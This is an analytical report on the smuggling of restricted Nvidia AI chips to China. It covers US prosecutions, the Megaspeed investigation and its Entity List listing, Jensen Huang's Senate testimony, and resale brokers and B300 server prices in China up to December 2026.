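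Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Gong faces up to ten years for conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to 20 for conspiring to break the export-control statute. On 8 December 2025, the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help clear their client. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material, having earlier indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors replied that nobody had a licence to send the chips to China at the time of the alleged offences, whatever the president decided later.

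Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He also postponed the trial without setting a new date.

### Janford, ALX and Earthmade

Janford Realtor LLC of Tampa, Florida, was a real estate company that never took part in a property transaction. Prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, worked with Jing Chen to find customers in China and then ordered Nvidia chips through Janford. The defendants allegedly conspired from September 2023 to November 2025 and received more than $3.8 million in wire transfers from China, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 took about 400 A100s to China. The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of about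 5,000, just above the control threshold, so 400 of them amount to only about 126 H100-equivalents. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200s, respectively.

The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, owned an Alabama company with a licence to distribute Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse him of supplying chips to the group (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). If they are right, one of the people who should have been checking Janford was part of the scheme. All four men, arrested in November 2025, face up to 20 years in prison on the export charges and on each count of money laundering.

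ALX Solutions, in California, allegedly made at least 21 export shipments between October 2022, the month of the first controls, and July 2025. The number of shipments gives little idea of how many chips were involved. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals, one from Pasadena and one from El Monte, with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on locating chips, treats the case as the clearest example of controls that govern sales without verifying where chips end up.

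The case against Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, also in California, is much larger. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 for smuggling, conspiring to break export-control law and conspiring to launder money, and officers arrested him two days later. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) values the servers he allegedly smuggled at more than $300 million. In the same announcement, an FBI official said Lui had sold them to the Chinese government, but the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles said only that they went to China.

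Earthmade allegedly bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permitted users. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers, priced at about $7.6 million, which Lui allegedly had shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged associates later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. At that price, about $281,000 a server, the alleged $300 million would buy around 1,070 servers. But the alleged shipments included high-end gaming chips as well as A100s and H100s, so the real number could be quite different.

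### Three men whose orders failed

Another group allegedly tried the same method but obtained no servers. Prosecutors accuse Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of conspiring from May 2023 to buy servers for China in the name of customers in Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for China. One company's compliance controls stopped the sale, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). An attempt to buy 500 more also failed.

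The men were unusually frank in writing. When Kelly drafted a pitch to potential partners in March 2024, Zheng allegedly replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", because it would attract the US government's attention.

Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the case proved its due diligence "works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The refusals kept more than a thousand servers from the group. But the men were not arrested until March 2026, nearly two and a half years after the October 2023 order, and they could approach other sellers in that time. CRN described them as indicted, but according to Gerut, in May 2026 the government still had until June to decide on formal charges.

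| Case | Quantity | Declared buyer or user | Transit | What exposed or stopped it | From start to first arrest or charge | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (Gatekeeper) | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s, exported or attempted (admitted) | Users in the US and Thailand | Singapore, Malaysia, Canada | Misclassified shipment, then a tip | 7 months for Hsu, about 2 years for Gong and Yuan | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; two men await trial |
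| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 machines stopped (alleged) | Janford itself | Malaysia, Thailand | Law enforcement stopped two shipments | 2 years 2 months | Four men indicted |
| ALX Solutions | At least 21 shipments (alleged) | Freight forwarders | Singapore, Malaysia | Shipping and payment records | 2 years 10 months | Two people charged |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million of servers (alleged) | Permitted users named in false documents | Malaysia, Singapore | Shipping and payment records | About 3 years | Owner indicted and arrested |
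| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,250 servers sought, none obtained (alleged) | Companies in Thailand | Thailand (planned) | Compliance checks blocked the sales | 2 years 10 months | Formal charges pending in May 2026 |

In December 2026 EconoTimes wrote that the five federal prosecutions it had reviewed, including the Super Micro case, had led to guilty pleas, judgments and a decision excluding key evidence. It did not say which case that decision came from, so the claim is hard to check against court records.

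### Why the sales went through

A seller who looked up Hao Global would have found a real, ten-year-old Texas company. Earthmade was a working server business, and Kovar notes that its website offered a wide range of Super Micro-based machines, so an order for more would have looked routine. Janford should have been easier to catch, since a property company has no obvious use for AI processors. Company registration is a weak test because anyone can revive or buy a dormant company.

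Closer checks might have exposed Hao Global. It had no history of buying such chips, and a visitor would have found an empty office. BIS did not list a lack of purchases before October 2022 as a warning sign until May 2025, the month the scheme ended. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Court papers do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said the open question was whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully.

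The declared destinations also helped, because exports of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed no licence at the time, and domestic sales never do. Without a licence application, BIS had no occasion to review the named user before shipment. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a Los Angeles case acknowledged that the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid when the goods left. BIS announced licence requirements for the three countries only in November 2026.

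Order size probably mattered too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Hao Global's first order equalled 0.06% of the $17.7 billion in revenue that Lenovo's infrastructure business had in 2025. Even the full 7,000 chips would have fitted in a data centre below BIS's 10-megawatt threshold. Hsu also bought in stages, starting with about 480 chips, while English allegedly tried to buy 750 servers at once and failed. The comparison is only suggestive, because English's sellers may have been stricter than Hsu's.

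Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this size probably could not supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that leading AI developers need. He thought the chips might still go to research institutions or military users, who often run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the military use, saying that China has more than enough chips of its own for it. It also argues that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense. The buyers in the Gatekeeper case paid $1 million to get one consignment back, so they evidently thought the chips were worth the money.

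The payments were harder to disguise than the goods. Hao Global had almost no assets, yet it took in more than $50 million that originated in China, some of it through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to Kovar, although shipping companies normally carry servers rather than buy them. Lenovo would have seen only a payment from a customer in Texas, but Hao Global's bank could more easily see where the money came from.

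## Megaspeed, a cloud company that bought billions of dollars of chips

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips in its own name and had real data centres to put them in. It imported far more chips than any broker in the American prosecutions. US investigators have suspected since 2024 that some of the chips went on to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and by late November 2026 no prosecutor had announced charges against it.

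### Imports of $4.6 billion

Between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips. Crypto News Navigator takes these figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. That is about $33,800 a chip, or $271,000 for a server of eight. The declared values look ordinary, since they are close to the $281,000 a server in the Earthmade order. C4ADS (2026) gives the same total but credits it to Bloomberg and The New York Times, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

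According to the Thai news outlet Thairath, more than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. The United States does not allow sales of these chips to China. If the Blackwell chips were all as powerful as a B200 and the rest matched an H100, the imports were equivalent to at least 220,000 H100s. That is enough for very large clusters, which Lennart Heim doubted schemes like Hao Global's could supply.

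A Malaysian subsidiary made many of the early purchases. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in 2025 that the subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the US branch of a Chinese company. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of the same investigation, names the supplier as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a server maker that the US government had sanctioned for aiding the Chinese military. Megaspeed therefore bought much of this hardware through at least one intermediary.

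Megaspeed rents out computing capacity, and its tenant at many sites is Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. US rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China. Having a large Chinese customer therefore gave Megaspeed a lawful reason to buy chips on this scale and is not evidence of diversion.

Its finances and premises looked less like those of a large cloud company. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites Singapore corporate records showing that Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. It must have started that year with about $33 million, so somebody else paid for most of the servers. Lenders, or customers paying in advance, could have done so lawfully. But a seller who wanted to know who was behind the orders would have needed to ask where the money came from.

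New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office on a weekday and found two employees. This is weaker evidence, because a cloud company's staff may work near its data centres, and Megaspeed also had offices in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

### The chips Nvidia did not see

Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, a Ben's Bites summary of Bloomberg's reporting. "Tens of thousands" implies a gap of at least 20,000 chips, or 15% of the imports. If Nvidia had counted 86,000, for example, the gap would be 50,000 chips, or 6,250 servers. Those would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price, more than three times the $510 million of diversion that prosecutors quantify in the Super Micro case.

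US officials noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. At 10 kilowatts a server, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell servers draw more than 10 kilowatts each. A 170-megawatt data centre is 17 times the size at which BIS tells exporters to look more closely, and is difficult to hide or fake.

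A gap of this kind does not prove smuggling, because the two counts were made by different people, probably at different times, and could differ for several reasons.

| Possible explanation | Would it break US rules? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers were in transit, in storage or waiting for power when Nvidia visited | No | Warehouse logs, and the same serial numbers later running at Megaspeed's sites |
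| Nvidia visited only some of the sites | No | A full list of leases, with power bills for the other sites |
| Customs data counted some servers twice, for example when they moved between Malaysia and Indonesia | No | Matching serial numbers in both countries' import filings |
| Megaspeed sold servers to another company | It depends on the buyer and the country | Sales contracts, and a new owner who can show the machines |
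| Megaspeed kept servers at undeclared sites for a Chinese-owned company | Probably, if that company controlled them | The names on the leases, power contracts and bank transfers |
| Someone sent the servers to China | Yes, without a licence | Freight bookings out of Malaysia or Indonesia, or the serial numbers turning up in China |

The dates of Nvidia's visits matter because the customs total runs to November 2025, and an inspection early that year would have missed everything that arrived later. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If large deliveries after that month explain the gap, investigators would want to know who supplied them.

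Checking serial numbers would be the best way to settle the disputed total. Nvidia knows which chips it sold to each server maker, and the server makers know which machines they sold to Megaspeed. Comparing those records with the machines at Megaspeed's sites would identify any missing servers. Inspectors would need to read the numbers electronically from running machines, because the Super Micro case shows that stickers are unreliable.

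The explanation that chips were waiting for installation becomes less plausible with time. By December 2026 the last of the imported chips had been in the region for at least a year, and an operator that still had them would gain a lot by showing them to an independent auditor. But a company under criminal investigation often says little on its lawyers' advice, even if it has a good answer.

In December 2025 Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. On 15 November 2026 it told the Associated Press that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and that media claims about it lacked verifiable evidence, but it did not address specific allegations. It said it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. In a separate statement, it said it had cooperated with BIS inspections. The lawyers' review would help outsiders only if it traced the chips and Megaspeed published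 the result.

### Who controlled the company

Megaspeed was incorporated in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer. In March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, the company changed its name to Megaspeed, and all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident. By November 2023, an entity owned by James Tan, a Singaporean businessman, held the shares, and the corporate records no longer listed Huang as a director.

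The headquarters rule took effect that same month, so Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licences if its parent company were Chinese. A Singaporean owner made a licence look unnecessary. The timing does not show that the rule was the reason for the transfer.

Megaspeed's corporate records seem to have been a poor guide to who was in charge, and a seller who relied on the company register would have missed Alice Huang. In May 2026, Culper Research quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying that Huang was "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, an investor that profits when a share price falls, so it had a financial interest in publishing the claim, but Singapore's government has since supported part of it. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as chief executive, chairperson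 and "one of the key controllers" at the time of its inquiry, which began in February 2025. The police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

In September 2026, C4ADS reported that Megaspeed had a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" (the people who ultimately own or control a company) who "may have ties" to China. This does not settle the licensing question, because someone with ties to China can own a company that is actually run from Singapore.

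### Separate investigations in Washington and Singapore

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments quoted in the Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The statement does not describe the activity. Trade data could have shown that a new company was importing more than it could plausibly use, but not where the servers went next.

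In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the police looked for offences under Singaporean law, mainly false declarations made when buying servers. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported in March that the authorities wanted to know whether Dell and Super Micro servers sent to Malaysia contained chips barred from China.

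The servers in the Megaspeed inquiry had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police were trying to find out whether they had then gone elsewhere. They needed records from Malaysia, any later destination and the supplier. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro gave only limited cooperation. Singapore asked US authorities for help with the company on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but had received little help by November 2026. By contrast, Super Micro says it helped the authorities in the Keelung case.

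In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The records could show how many chips Megaspeed should have had, but they would be incomplete for servers that came through Inspur's subsidiary or another seller unless Nvidia's partners had reported every final customer.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, a month after the records request. The decision looks like a response to that request, though the joint statement gives no reason. A "no sell" decision stops Nvidia's own sales to a customer but doesn't establish that the customer did anything wrong.

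BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, with the company's agreement, and interviewed Alice Huang. If the agents saw only premises in Singapore, they could not have counted the servers, which were supposed to be in Malaysia. They could have asked who owned the company, who paid for the hardware and where it was, but they would have needed site visits to verify the hardware's location.

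The ministry said Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only that day. The two governments had been investigating the company separately for at least four months. Each had powers the other lacked. American officials could demand records from US suppliers, and Singapore's police could question Megaspeed's executives and hold their passports.

The police interviewed Alice Huang on the day of the check and kept her passport for eight months. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning. She left on 26 February. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people remains open, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

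Accounts conflict about what happened next in Washington. According to the joint statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the Justice Department "took the lead role in the criminal investigation" after the June check. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) likewise attributes the pause in Commerce's inquiry to the Justice Department.

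According to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, the New York Times reported a different cause on 9 November 2026. The newspaper said Commerce halted its inquiry and passed it on after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said that senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. Commerce replied that the officials had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the inquiry. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, dates the contact to August 2025 and reads the joint statement as an attempt to show that the investigation never stopped.

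These accounts are partly compatible, because Commerce could have paused its own work while the Justice Department continued the investigation. They differ on whether Nvidia's approach caused the handover, and the public statements do not resolve that.

### Why the public learned so late

Newspapers reported in 2025 that the US was scrutinizing Megaspeed, but the Singaporean and US governments gave their own accounts only in November 2026. Singapore published its statement on 12 November, and the US departments followed four days later.

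Some US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, a claim Beijing rejects. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

The Department of Justice (2026) said in the joint statement that the departments do not normally comment on open investigations. This makes sense in smuggling cases, because a suspect who learns of an investigation can move servers and destroy records. But Megaspeed's chief executive knew about the investigation by 24 June 2025 at the latest, because federal agents had interviewed her. After that, secrecy could still protect witnesses and the details of the evidence, but it also kept server makers, lenders and data-centre landlords from learning about the risk.

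Nvidia's "no sell" list applied only to Nvidia. The government's equivalent is the Entity List, BIS's public list of foreign companies that nobody may supply with controlled American goods without a licence. On 23 November 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the list, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. During that time, another seller that saw no red flags had no official notice not to supply Megaspeed.

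The delay caused a public dispute within the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying other departments had pushed for a listing but "Commerce had the pen", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was careful not to upset China. On this account, both diplomacy and the strength of the evidence affected the timing.

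BIS listed Megaspeed along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, several of them Megaspeed affiliates. It will presume denial of any licence application to supply them. Its stated reason for the listings is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS does not claim in the rule that diversion occurred. BIS can list a company on much less evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction, so the listing adds little to what the public knows about the missing chips.

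One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny cites through CNBC. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to defend itself.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also questioned whether the listing could block sales of AI chips at all. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS left out a footnote that it often uses to extend a listing to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS rejected this reading and said that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made. A Commerce official added that existing rules already covered such chips. If so, the footnote would have been redundant, but a future defendant could still cite its absence to argue that the listing doesn't cover chips made abroad.

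### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after his resignation. On 3 December 2026 he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. He told its chairman that, "regretfully", he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

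In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He acknowledged that recent reports raised further questions, and said Nvidia was still investigating and would cooperate with government inquiries. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so.

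Both assurances are narrower than they sound. The second covers only what Nvidia sold, but Inspur's subsidiary supplied most of the nearly $2 billion in early purchases. The legal test of knowledge also covers more than a chief executive's beliefs. Jensen Huang could have sincerely thought that Megaspeed was honest while someone else at Nvidia had reason to doubt it. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 shows that it saw a risk by then, but this is consistent with Huang's statement, because a company can drop a customer as a precaution.

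Megaspeed had shown several warning signs before that. It was new to the business, its former parent was Chinese, and it was ordering far more than its own assets could pay for. Each sign could have been innocent during an AI boom, when many new cloud companies were borrowing heavily to buy chips. Together they justified looking closely at who owned the company and counting all of its hardware. Nvidia inspected the data centres, but the reported gap suggests that its visits did not cover all the chips or that some were no longer there.

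Its record elsewhere is mixed. In Taiwan, one of its managers allegedly helped a false buyer pass the site inspection. The group around Stanley Yi Zheng, however, failed to obtain any servers, and Nvidia cited that failure as proof that its checks worked. Nvidia says a global team assesses potential sales and looks for warning signs.

According to the testimony, Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to Jensen Huang. These changes could help the compliance team stop a large sale when sales staff object, and intelligence staff could investigate a customer beyond what the company register shows. To count chips in another company's data centre, Nvidia also needs a right to enter it or a way to check remotely.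 It has developed software called Fleet Intelligence for remote checks. Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Senators from both parties were sceptical of Huang. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg, 2026) describes his testimony as "shifting". Two days earlier, he had answered House members' questions in private for about 11 hours. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department did not list Megaspeed until November, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

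## The resale market for restricted chips inside China

A smuggled server is usually resold after it reaches China, because the people who bring it in rarely run it themselves. Distributors, brokers and data-centre suppliers connect the smugglers with the operators. Many of these intermediaries advertise because they need customers and resale is legal in China, which makes them easier for reporters to observe than the exporters earlier in the chain.

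### From small shops to large resellers

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted Nvidia chips on online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips available each month. In August The New York Times counted nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell such chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described one order of 2,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which collects this reporting, uses the vendor counts to help estimate total smuggling. The two lists probably overlap, and a shop that claims to have chips may have none.

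A year later at least one reseller was working on a much larger scale. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips had reached China in about three months after the H20 ban in April. One company, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million worth of them. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips. The Financial Times described the B200 as the "most sought-after — and widely available" chip.

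The servers came from several makers, including Super Micro, Dell and Asus. The Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them, according to PC Gamer. Nvidia told the newspaper there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's Senate testimony in December 2026.

For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a team from Gamers Nexus, which reviews computer hardware mostly for gamers, spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Taiwan and several mainland cities. They recorded more than 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, users, repairers and traders, each of whom led them to at least one other person. Several interviewees described the official attitude to the trade with the same idiom, "open one eye, close one eye". Interviews like these are good for finding out how the trade works, but they cannot show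 how big it is, and the team's figure of billions of dollars a year does not come from a count.

*Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, September 2026) also puts sales to China in the billions of dollars. In the same month, Asia Times described an investigation into how the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker freely exported Nvidia's most advanced chips through a loophole in the Entity List rules. If that is right, some of the chips supplied to Chinese users left the United States without anyone having to forge a document.

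### Brokers, deposits and defaults

*倒卖B300*, a report by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), is the most detailed account of the market in 2026. It describes people trying to make money from B300 servers in Shenzhen, where former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had become brokers. One broker, whom the magazine calls Zhou Zijie, went to a hotel where he had heard an owner of B300s was staying. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside, and every one he asked was another middleman.

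Zhou completed no sales in two months. One supplier would sell him a server only if he also signed for eight more to be delivered later. Some of his potential customers were also unreliable, and one sent fake screenshots of large bank transactions. His experience is a reason to be careful with vendor counts, since dozens of brokers may be offering the same few machines.

Real stock does exist. In September 2026 another broker visited three warehouses in Hong Kong and counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers. He was helping a Shenzhen company buy servers containing restricted AMD chips. The group could not get the payment to the seller in Hong Kong. A mainland trading company took over the payment, customs and transport, and the broker earned nothing.

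A buyer who cannot find a server in stock can order one for future delivery. 财经杂志 saw a contract from 8 September that priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. The seller would owe 5% of the contract value for late delivery, or 30% plus a full refund if it sold the goods to another buyer.

Even the larger penalty was too small to deter sellers from breaking contracts when prices were rising quickly. Suppose a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, and by the time it arrives buyers in Shenzhen will pay 13 million. Selling it to someone else brings in an extra 6 million yuan, so the seller is still 3.9 million ahead after paying the 2.1 million penalty. Zhou said that servers available for immediate sale had generally come from broken contracts.

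Resale itself may be legal, but the buyer has little legal protection, because a court may not enforce a contract for goods of irregular origin. The magazine also warns that brokers, financiers and hauliers could be liable in China as accomplices if a server was smuggled past Chinese customs.

A supplier told the magazine that servers ordered through Nvidia's main distributors have to be switched on in a third country before they go to Hong Kong and the mainland. This would defeat an inspection at installation, because the machines are genuine and run where the buyer said they would until somebody moves them. Nvidia did inspect some large orders. Epoch AI cites a broker calling himself William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require a site visit by Nvidia staff.

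### Data-centre suppliers

Many Chinese technology companies want computing power without owning the servers. Reuters' sources said in April 2026 that these companies avoided keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. This creates a business for companies that buy the servers and rent them out.

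A former investment banker told 财经杂志 that she and her friends had built a data centre in Guizhou, in south-western China. It had about 512 H200 machines, 128 H100 machines and 64 B300 machines. They rented all of them to one large internet company, so an investigator would not find the restricted chips in that company's accounts.

Another alleged buyer is Sharetronic Data Technology, a little-known listed company. Arbiterz's *U.S. Probe Reveals $92 Million Flow of Restricted AI Chips* summarises a Bloomberg report that Sharetronic received about $92 million worth of Super Micro servers with restricted chips. The company denies any formal relationship with Super Micro, although Bloomberg's documents reportedly suggest otherwise.

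One vendor in Shenzhen said that he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Chips that reach Shenzhen may therefore leave China again.

### What public tenders show

Chinese universities and state bodies publish many of their purchases, which gives researchers a written record that the private trade lacks. In 2024 Reuters found ten Chinese entities that had acquired restricted chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. These purchases did not prove smuggling, because the chips could have entered China before the ban, as a commentator quoted by IT Brew (2024) pointed out. The same year, C4ADS and The New York Times reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips.

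C4ADS has since looked at a later period, in which old stock is a less likely explanation. It searched contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11,942,350 yuan or about $1.7 million. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives some examples:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract that included four A100s. Its supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.
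- Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China before the 2023 rule, and ten gaming cards. It said they were for controlling a container terminal remotely.
- Peking University's Health Science Centre bought Nvidia networking equipment for a medical AI system in the same lot as a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server.

Dividing $1.7 million by 56 gives only a rough price of about $30,000 a chip. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products, so the supplier could decide how much of the total to assign to each item. The amount for a "server" may also include memory, storage and installation. An average over different models is also a poor guide to the price of any one of them, since an A100 is worth far less than an H200.

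The military also tried to buy chips. Costello (2026), writing for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and mapped a supply network of 374 companies. Tom's Hardware reports that about 500 of the records show military units trying to get Nvidia hardware. The records run from 2019 to 2025, so some predate the controls. Many are only requests, and even an awarded contract shows only that a supplier promised a chip, not that it was delivered.

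C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. A search like this can only find goods that the shipper described correctly, so it would have missed the chips labelled as "adapters" in the Gatekeeper case.

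C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It found 56 chips, while Epoch AI infers about 24,000 from the Financial Times' reporting. The difference is mainly because private companies do not have to publish what they buy.

### Prices from 2024 to December 2026

Epoch AI's collection of reported deals from 2024 and 2025 includes two with both a cost and a selling price. In one, about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million sold for $103 million, or 2.1 times as much. In the other, 4,800 chips that cost $180 million sold for $230 million, or 1.3 times as much.

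The selling prices in the two deals differed much less than the markups. Buyers paid about $51,500 a chip in the first deal and $47,900 in the second. The difference in markup came almost entirely from the sellers' costs, which were about $25,000 a chip in the first deal and $37,500 in the second. Part of that gap may be error, because the $50 million figure is only approximate. William's order for 2,400 chips came to $50,000 a chip. Semafor's July 2024 price of $37,500 a chip was lower than all three of these selling prices.

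The B300 has the fullest price record. A server with eight of these chips cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million by 30 April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). By June it cost more than 8 million, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which draws on Financial Times interviews with traders. The latest price is $3 million, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited in 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026).

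| Date | B300 server price in China | In US dollars | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan | $0.57 million | 1.1 | The Next Web |
| 30 April 2026 | About 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | 2.0 | OODA Loop |
| Early August 2026, delivery in 8 to 12 weeks | About 9.1 million yuan | $1.35 million | 2.5 | 财经杂志 |
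| 8 September 2026, delivery in 4 to 8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan | $1.5 million | 2.8 | 财经杂志 |
| September 2026, immediate delivery | Over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026, immediate delivery | Over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| Early December 2026 | Not given in yuan | $3.0 million | 5.5 | 方 |

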